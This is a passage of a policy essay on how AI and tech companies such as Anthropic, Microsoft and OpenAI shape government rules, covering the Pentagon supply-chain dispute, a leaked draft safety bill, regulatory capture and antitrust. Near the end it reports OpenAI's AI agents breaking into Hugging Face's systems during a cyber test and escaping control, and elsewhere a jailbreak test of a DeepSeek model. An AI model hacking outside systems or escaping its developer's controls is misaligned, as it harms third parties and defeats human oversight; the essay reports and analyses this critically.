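Microsoft's treatment of an Israeli military unit is better evidence of independence. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, a surveillance agency, kept a huge store of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then ordered another review, and in September Smith announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

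Smith said that Microsoft's business records supported parts of the reporting and that the company had not looked at the customer's data. He also said that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. The company kept supplying Israel with cybersecurity services.

Here Microsoft enforced a limit on a close American ally, and presented this as applying its own terms rather than obeying a government. But it acted only after journalists had exposed the practice and employees had protested, and Unit 8200 could move its data to another provider. American law also left Microsoft free to make this choice. It was much less free in Khan's case, because American companies risk heavy penalties for serving people under sanctions. A state that expects disputes with the American government would therefore learn more from Khan's case than from Unit 8200's.

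### Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also concerned surveillance, but this time the customer was the company's home government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed chronology. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The agencies' terms were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

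In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. A use could therefore be lawful even if Anthropic thought the law should forbid it.

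On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

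Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, when Anthropic received notice of it, his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

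In the memorandum giving the department's reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had asked for a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

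The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A Pentagon procurement statute | A 2018 law on supply-chain security across government |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
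| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company, though she accepted that the department was free to buy AI from other companies.

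The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Its majority held that the 2018 law required no bad motive. Anthropic could not secretly access an installed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. The two courts did disagree about motive, since the majority found no causal link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

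On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

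### Can a company restrain a state by contract?

Anthropic wrote limits on state conduct into its terms of sale, which was quicker than the UN negotiations that Microsoft tried to influence. The limits applied to a powerful military from the start of the contract, without the consent of any other state.

But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The department could also buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. One company's terms can restrain a government only if its competitors insist on the same terms. Some employees of OpenAI and Google apparently wanted their companies to do so, since they filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

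Hegseth also objected on principle that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses.

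The objection is weak against a company that declines to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It is stronger if commanders would need a company's permission during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the arrangement would have given a private company a say in individual military decisions.

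Amodei later asked Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons at home. Such a ban would avoid this difficulty, because elected representatives would set the limit and it would bind every supplier. But legislation is slower than a contract, and Congress has not acted on the request.

### Does resistance impress other governments?

Anthropic presented evidence in court that its refusal might lose it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. This gives foreign governments good reason to be less doubtful that the company believes in its own limits.

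However, the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Anthropic's terms let the US government use Claude to analyse intelligence on everyone else and to carry out cyberattacks, which Microsoft had promised never to help with. The limit on autonomous weapons would protect foreigners too, but Anthropic based it largely on what current models could do reliably, so the case for it might weaken as models improve. To someone in Brazil or Indonesia, Anthropic's position could look more like an argument about Americans' rights than a proposed rule for all states.

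The punishment also showed how much pressure Washington can apply. A foreign government might admire Anthropic for resisting and still wonder whether the company, or a less stubborn competitor, would resist next time. The appeals court's reasoning also applies to foreign buyers. If the Pentagon may distrust an American supplier because the supplier trains each new version of its model, another country's defence ministry may distrust it for the same reason, and may also worry that Washington could influence the training.

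Anthropic's resistance did not end its relationship with the government either. In April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model and talked with the White House about working together, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun using the model. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. A foreign intelligence service would see it as a sign that Anthropic was still a useful partner to American intelligence.

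The dispute probably makes other states more likely to believe that Anthropic is sincere, but less confident that it can keep its promises against its government's wishes. This is an inference from those states' interests, and their own statements would be better evidence.

### Who learned first about the broken cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic was working with the government that had blacklisted it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them, and users have to move to other algorithms. The companies pointed to post-quantum standards that the findings do not affect, published by NIST, the US standards agency.

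The companies say in the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The government's own warnings, issued three days earlier, were not entirely consistent. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements of 5 December to calm people. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the companies' cooperation to "America's commercial leadership and our national security".

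Other states have reason to worry, because the NSA spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. If it learned enough to exploit the weaknesses, it could read traffic that other countries still believed to be secure, including messages it had recorded years before. Because the companies gave no dates, outsiders cannot tell how long a head start the NSA had. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes such knowledge as becoming the "private holding" of two labs and the officials they consult.

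Washington could share the details with its allies, but they would know only what it chose to tell them, and other countries would have less information.

The case for withholding the methods is strong, because publishing them would give criminals and every intelligence service a working attack long before hospitals and banks could replace their algorithms. Telling a government early also makes sense, since agencies such as the NSA can tell operators of the most sensitive networks to replace theirs first. The remedy is public and available to any country, including China. The companies add that labs outside the United States also do such research, so keeping quiet would not have stopped others from finding the same weaknesses.

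These reasons justify secrecy about the methods better than they justify telling only one government first. In 2014, Microsoft asked states to report software flaws to the manufacturer, which could fix them for everyone. Mathematics has no equivalent of the manufacturer, but the companies could have asked to brief several governments at once, or a group of cryptographers from different countries. That would have increased the risk of a leak, and Washington might have objected. But it would also have given other states some evidence that the companies were protecting them as well as the United States.

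A company could act responsibly and still lose some standing abroad. If Anthropic or OpenAI later proposes an international rule on disclosing dangerous AI discoveries, other governments can ask whether the company would tell them about such discoveries or only tell the US government.

### Must democracies lead?

Anthropic does not claim to be neutral between the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI and recommends tighter controls on chips to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It gives several reasons:

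- **Rules.** The political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for its use, and elected governments should have that responsibility.
- **Repression.** Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punish dissent. AI could do this work on a far larger scale.
- **Military power.** Had a Chinese lab built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its ability to find and combine software flaws.
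- **Safety.** In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them.
- **Bargaining.** The United States has the best prospects of productive safety talks with China when its own models are far ahead.

The argument about repression is the strongest because it holds even if democracies sometimes behave badly. In the Pentagon dispute, an elected government demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance and punished it for refusing. But Anthropic could criticise that government publicly, sue it and win in one of two courts, which a Chinese company could hardly expect to do.

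To support its safety argument, Anthropic cites figures on Chinese practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support concern about Chinese models, but a national lead would not remove competition within the United States. OpenAI and Google loosened their safety frameworks to allow for the actions of competitors, including other American companies. A lead over China makes AI safer only if the leading companies use the time to be careful, as Amodei asked them to do in September.

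Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but objects to the coalition Amodei wants to build around it. The dangers would cross the coalition's borders, since an engineered disease would infect members and non-members alike. Inspectors also need access to the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and states are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Ryan notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections included rivals as well as friends. In Amodei's plan, by contrast, developing countries appear mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan would start a process in the UN General Assembly and eventually give a body with wider membership the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

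One reply to Ryan is that Amodei would admit countries that met the coalition's standards. Their admission could make the coalition larger without answering Ryan's point about authorship, since they would be accepting a text that others had written.

A better reply is that a small group can act sooner. Ryan acknowledges that universal agreement can be hard to reach. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that governments should start early. But if Amodei is right that a much more dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within months, a UN inspection system would come too late. Democracies could regulate their own companies now while they negotiate more widely. The coalition's rules would then be a starting point for a global norm, and other states would have to be free to change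 them.

China is the hardest case for the coalition, since no global limit on frontier AI can work without China. The claim about bargaining is therefore especially important here, but the nuclear precedent gives it little support. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The first SALT agreements, the model for the treaty Anthropic has suggested, came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. AI may be different because Chinese labs want American chips, which gives Washington something to offer. But Anthropic wants to keep those chips out of China, and the United States cannot offer them in negotiations if it has ruled out ever supplying them.

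## Commercial interests behind proposed rules

A government that receives a company's proposal also has to consider what the company could earn from it. Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition.

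Commercial interest can distort a proposed rule in three ways. The rule may cost smaller rivals proportionally more than it costs the company that wrote it. It may be a mild law that prevents a stricter one. Or it may assign the difficult duties to others, such as governments or auditors. People acting in good faith can also write rules that happen to suit their employer.

### Burdening smaller rivals

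Some costs of obeying a law barely depend on a company's size. A small AI developer may need much the same security and testing as a large one. Suppose a law costs every company it covers a fixed $100 million a year. The last column adds an exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
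| $50 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| $500 million | 20% | 0% |
| $100 million | 100% | 0% |

The exemption protects the smallest companies, but those that outgrow it face the full cost at once. A company whose revenue grew from $500 million to $501 million would owe a fifth of its revenue, so it might put off growing or sell itself to a larger competitor. The mid-sized companies that still pay may well be the $50 billion company's most serious challengers.

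A threshold based on computing power covers a start-up with few sales that trains a very large model, but not a big company that only builds products on other people's models. Few small companies can afford such training now. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will cross a fixed threshold, and better training methods may make models below it dangerous too.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic praised the law for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI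 research and development. According to the article, the proposal would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

The spending test would cover a company with large investors but few customers. In the illustration, a company with $400 million in revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget would pay $100 million, which is a quarter of its revenue but only a twelfth of its research budget. Anthropic also wanted penalties tied to global revenue, which would avoid a fixed fine that is significant only for small companies.

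These thresholds rebut the simplest accusation, that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. But they don't remove every advantage of size, as the EU's 2018 data protection law shows. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers.

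The websites were choosing whom to trust with their own legal risk. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer whose safety practices must by law be audited by outsiders over a smaller one that is exempt. The smaller developer saves money through the exemption but could lose customers because of it.

### The October draft bill

The concern about forestalling stricter law became concrete on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) sets out how the government could stop a model under the draft:

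1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess the company and its frontier models. They report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.
2. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
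3. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
4. No other federal agency or official may suspend the model.

Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

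Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the damage and casualty thresholds in Anthropic's draft mirror those in California's SB 53. SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and describe in its safety framework, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could act. A threshold that is reasonable for a safety framework may be far too high for deciding when to stop a model, especially when the government must also show that the danger is imminent.

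The draft was narrower than the power Anthropic had requested in June, and much narrower than the one Amodei outlined on 30 November.

| | June proposal | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The government, or private testers it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | The government or licensed testers |
| Who can stop a model? | The government | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, relying on the tests |
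| What can they stop? | Release | Release or use | Release and internal training |

Anthropic at first defended the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, then gave a longer explanation, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

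Cimino said the draft put the June proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Cimino argued that courts should guard against abuse of a substantial power, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

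This explains why the draft lacked a slowdown, since Amodei had proposed one only a month earlier. It does not explain why the draft let evaluators certify themselves, even though the June proposal required the government to authorise and inspect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

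Cimino compared the court procedure to existing emergency rules on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that a lost court case over a workplace hazard does limited harm, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government stop a model first, then let the company challenge the decision quickly. He noted that American workplace law already lets officials seek an emergency order without first notifying the employer.

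### Would the draft have blocked stronger rules?

Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both would override the main frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably have made a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

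Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model. States would also have lost much of their power, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Amodei had argued in June that detailed laws become outdated quickly, which is a good reason to let an agency update them.

Hashim found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. Cimino argued that some members of Congress will not pass an AI law unless it overrides some state laws, and that a strong national standard could be worth that concession. Mowshowitz answered that a bill circulated by a company is an opening request in a negotiation, and if it already contains the compromises, the other side will ask for more.

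Anthropic may have been worried about government punishment as well as profit. The Trump administration had spent much of 2026 trying to punish the company, and one federal court had found part of that effort unlawful. That experience gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge between itself and government officials. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought this fear had shaped the draft and that Anthropic had put its own protection ahead of the public's.

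Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws, which Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough". About six weeks later, Amodei called for a federal floor that states could mostly exceed. The company may have changed its position because of public criticism, which the leak made possible, or it may have been heading there anyway. In the draft, Anthropic had told lawmakers what it was prepared to accept, rather than what it hoped for, as in its earlier public essays.

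### Moving responsibility onto others

Critics had already complained that Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention bound states but not the companies that sell insecure software.

In AI, responsibility is most likely to shift to outside evaluators. A company that has passed an audit can point to the auditor when something goes wrong, even if the company chose and paid for the audit. Anthropic's draft allowed companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This condition prevents a company from paying an evaluator only for a favorable result, but it does not stop the company from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

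Karpf makes the same objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have the force of government behind them. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earned a fraction of what the company's staff beside them earned, many would eventually apply to work for the company.

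A legal requirement, which Amodei asked for in November, would address part of this problem. Public funding, or a rule that the government assigns evaluators to companies, would address more of it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who said that such auditing remains "company-controlled" until companies make their commitments definite and public.

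### Lobbying, elections and other influence

Federal disclosures show that Anthropic spent about $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $0.7 million in 2024. OpenAI spent about $3 million, up from $1.8 million. Meta spent more than $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. These reports list the bills a company discussed but not what it asked for, so Anthropic's draft could circulate among lawmakers without the public knowing its contents.

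The sums spent on elections are larger. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who is acting in a personal capacity. It favours a single national AI policy over separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

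These figures mix money raised, given and planned, so they cannot be added up to a total for the industry. They do show that AI companies and their leaders were funding opposite sides. A lawmaker who supported strict rules could expect help from one AI company and well-funded opposition from people at others.

Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described members of Congress as facing heavy lobbying and growing demands from voters. It also noted that Congress has often stalled on technology policy. These delays benefit companies that want no new law.

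Spending captures only some of the ways companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture in the United States. They counted how many of the interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
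| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The industry's high status among officials | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. This differs from the accusation that AI companies use strict rules to destroy competitors. The sample is small, and the counts record what experts noticed, not how well each channel works. The interviews also took place before the large election spending. Still, agenda-setting describes Amodei's essays well. Within days of the September essay, politicians and competitors were discussing his plan, and he had not needed to lobby anyone privately to start that discussion.

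### The capture charge and the replies

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

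Amodei's argument about start-ups was stronger than Sacks's, at least for SB 53. Sacks might have made a better case by arguing that the thresholds protected Anthropic from medium-sized competitors. He also had his own interests, as a venture capitalist and a member of an administration that wanted fewer AI rules.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to the September plan on different grounds. According to Huamani and Chan, he warned that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. His objection would apply even if the standards were inexpensive, because a company excluded from the agreement would have to follow rules that its larger competitors had written. So would its home government if the rules spread abroad. His concern had some basis, since The Information's *Anthropic,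 OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his plan.

Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, however sincere he is. In Karpf's view, Amodei supports regulation only where it gives the company a comparative advantage, for example by requiring competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Anthropic has made a similar point in favour of SB 53, describing it as formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". It saw this as a way to stop companies from quietly abandoning those practices under competitive pressure.

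A law that requires every company to adopt one company's existing practices costs that company the least, but it may also make the public safer. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. If so, a debate over new laws could distract from enforcing the existing ones.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that several of its proposals would bind Anthropic most. A rule for the most capable models applies first to whoever builds them, and by November Anthropic's best public model led some independent rankings. The strength of this reply depends on the details of the rule. The waiting period that Amodei proposed would shrink a leading company's advantage if competitors behind it could keep working. But if the wait applied equally to everyone near the frontier, it could help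 keep the companies in their current order. Amodei's outline covers companies "at or near" the frontier, so who benefits would depend partly on how broadly "near" is defined.

They can also point out that some competitors oppose the proposals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to AI provisions in a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported. Meta opposed any review before release. This counts against an industry-wide conspiracy but not against Karpf's charge, because competitors would be expected to oppose a rule that gave Anthropic an advantage.

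The reactions of people with no AI products to sell are better evidence. Encode supported the Massachusetts bill alongside Anthropic, but Encode's general counsel later said Anthropic's October draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode evidently judged each of the company's texts by its contents. Governments could do the same, though a foreign ministry with few AI specialists may find it harder.

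### The antitrust suit

An agreement among companies to produce less is usually considered a cartel under the law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now makes Elon Musk's Grok models. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

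American antitrust law distinguishes between several things that the companies might have been doing:

- **Acting alone.** A company may slow its own research whenever it likes.
- **Saying similar things.** Competitors who behave alike have not broken the law unless they agreed to do so, and the subscribers would have to show an agreement.
- **Asking for a law.** Companies may generally petition the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition.
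- **Agreeing privately to slow down.** This is the dangerous case. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would make buildings less safe.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said they did not need to wait for one. Gomez objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in *AI & Antitrust*, a November 2026 publication by the US Chamber of Commerce, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

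Guidance could allow companies to share information about dangerous behaviour while forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. It would probably not protect an agreement on how fast to improve their models, which is the part of Amodei's plan that most resembles a cartel. A law would be a safer and more convincing way to limit that pace. Legislators could hear from Cohere and from customers, and a court could enforce the limit against the companies that proposed it.

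The suit could also weaken an honest proposal. Lawyers may now advise executives to say less publicly about what they hope competitors will do, even though governments need to know whether the leading companies would accept a common limit.

### Incentives from the stock market

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the share price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

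In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already used the planned flotation to test Amodei's sincerity, observing that he was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay the flotation. OpenAI did postpone its own, and Basu reports that Altman said it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not mean giving up on raising money.

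Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Saying that a product might endanger the world also implies that it is powerful. When Amodei proposed his June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would also suspect Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

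If Anthropic slows down alone, its public shareholders may see customers leave for OpenAI or Google. If the law slows every company, Anthropic loses some growth but keeps its market position. It therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a common rule, in addition to any safety reason. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated public mission against profit. This legally allows them to accept a loss but does not require it.

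Anthropic's share price gives little sign that investors feared Amodei's proposals. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the flotation, but by 4 December, four days after he called for a speed limit, they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Investors may have doubted that Congress would act, or thought that a limit on everybody would keep Anthropic ahead. Much else was happening that week, so the price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

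Anthropic's theory of how it makes AI safer also makes its commercial and safety motives hard to separate. Amodei calls the theory a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company pulls competitors towards better practices because it attracts recruits and customers. He admits a tension, because the approach works best for the leader, but leading also speeds up the whole field. On this view, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps safety. The view may be correct, but it gives the company a principled argument for nearly every profitable decision, and outsiders cannot easily tell when that argument has stopped being true.

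### When an author fails its own standard

Microsoft spent years proposing rules for how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2023, hackers linked to China stole one of its signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that give people access to their email. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China.

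The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that the US government set up, investigated the attack. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company's security culture was "inadequate" and needed "an overhaul". The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after an outage, and had not automated the process. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

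The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed activity records that came only with a more expensive licence. Customers on cheaper licences had less chance of noticing, which fits badly with the Tech Accord's promise to defend all customers everywhere. Microsoft later made more of these records available at no extra charge. In June 2024, Smith told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem described in the review, and Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security.

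The failure does not show that Microsoft's norms for states were wrong. If anything, a successful state attack on a cloud service used by governments shows why restraint would be valuable. But the failure does damage Smith's side of the bargain and strengthen the old complaint about the industry's negligence. A state negotiating with Microsoft could reasonably ask for binding duties on software companies in exchange for accepting its own.

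In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Basu recounts a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

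Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards two months after the break-in, and OpenAI published its principles for keeping people in control two weeks after California sued. A sceptical diplomat could see these as attempts to shift attention from OpenAI's conduct to everyone's. But the break-in gave OpenAI's warnings a factual basis that few earlier proposals had.

The same failure can therefore make a company's diagnosis more believable and its promises less believable, which changes the rules others should accept from it. After the break-in, OpenAI's evidence about how its agents escaped would be valuable to any government writing a standard. Its opinion that a company can judge its own safeguards would be worth much less, and California is now asking a court to judge OpenAI's safeguards instead.

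## When an interested party's advice deserves belief

A government can learn something from a company's advice on a rule even when it knows the company would profit from that rule. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled how much can be learned in an unfavourable case, where the adviser is biased, the adviser gives up nothing by making a claim, and nobody can check whether the claim is true.

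### How much a biased expert can convey

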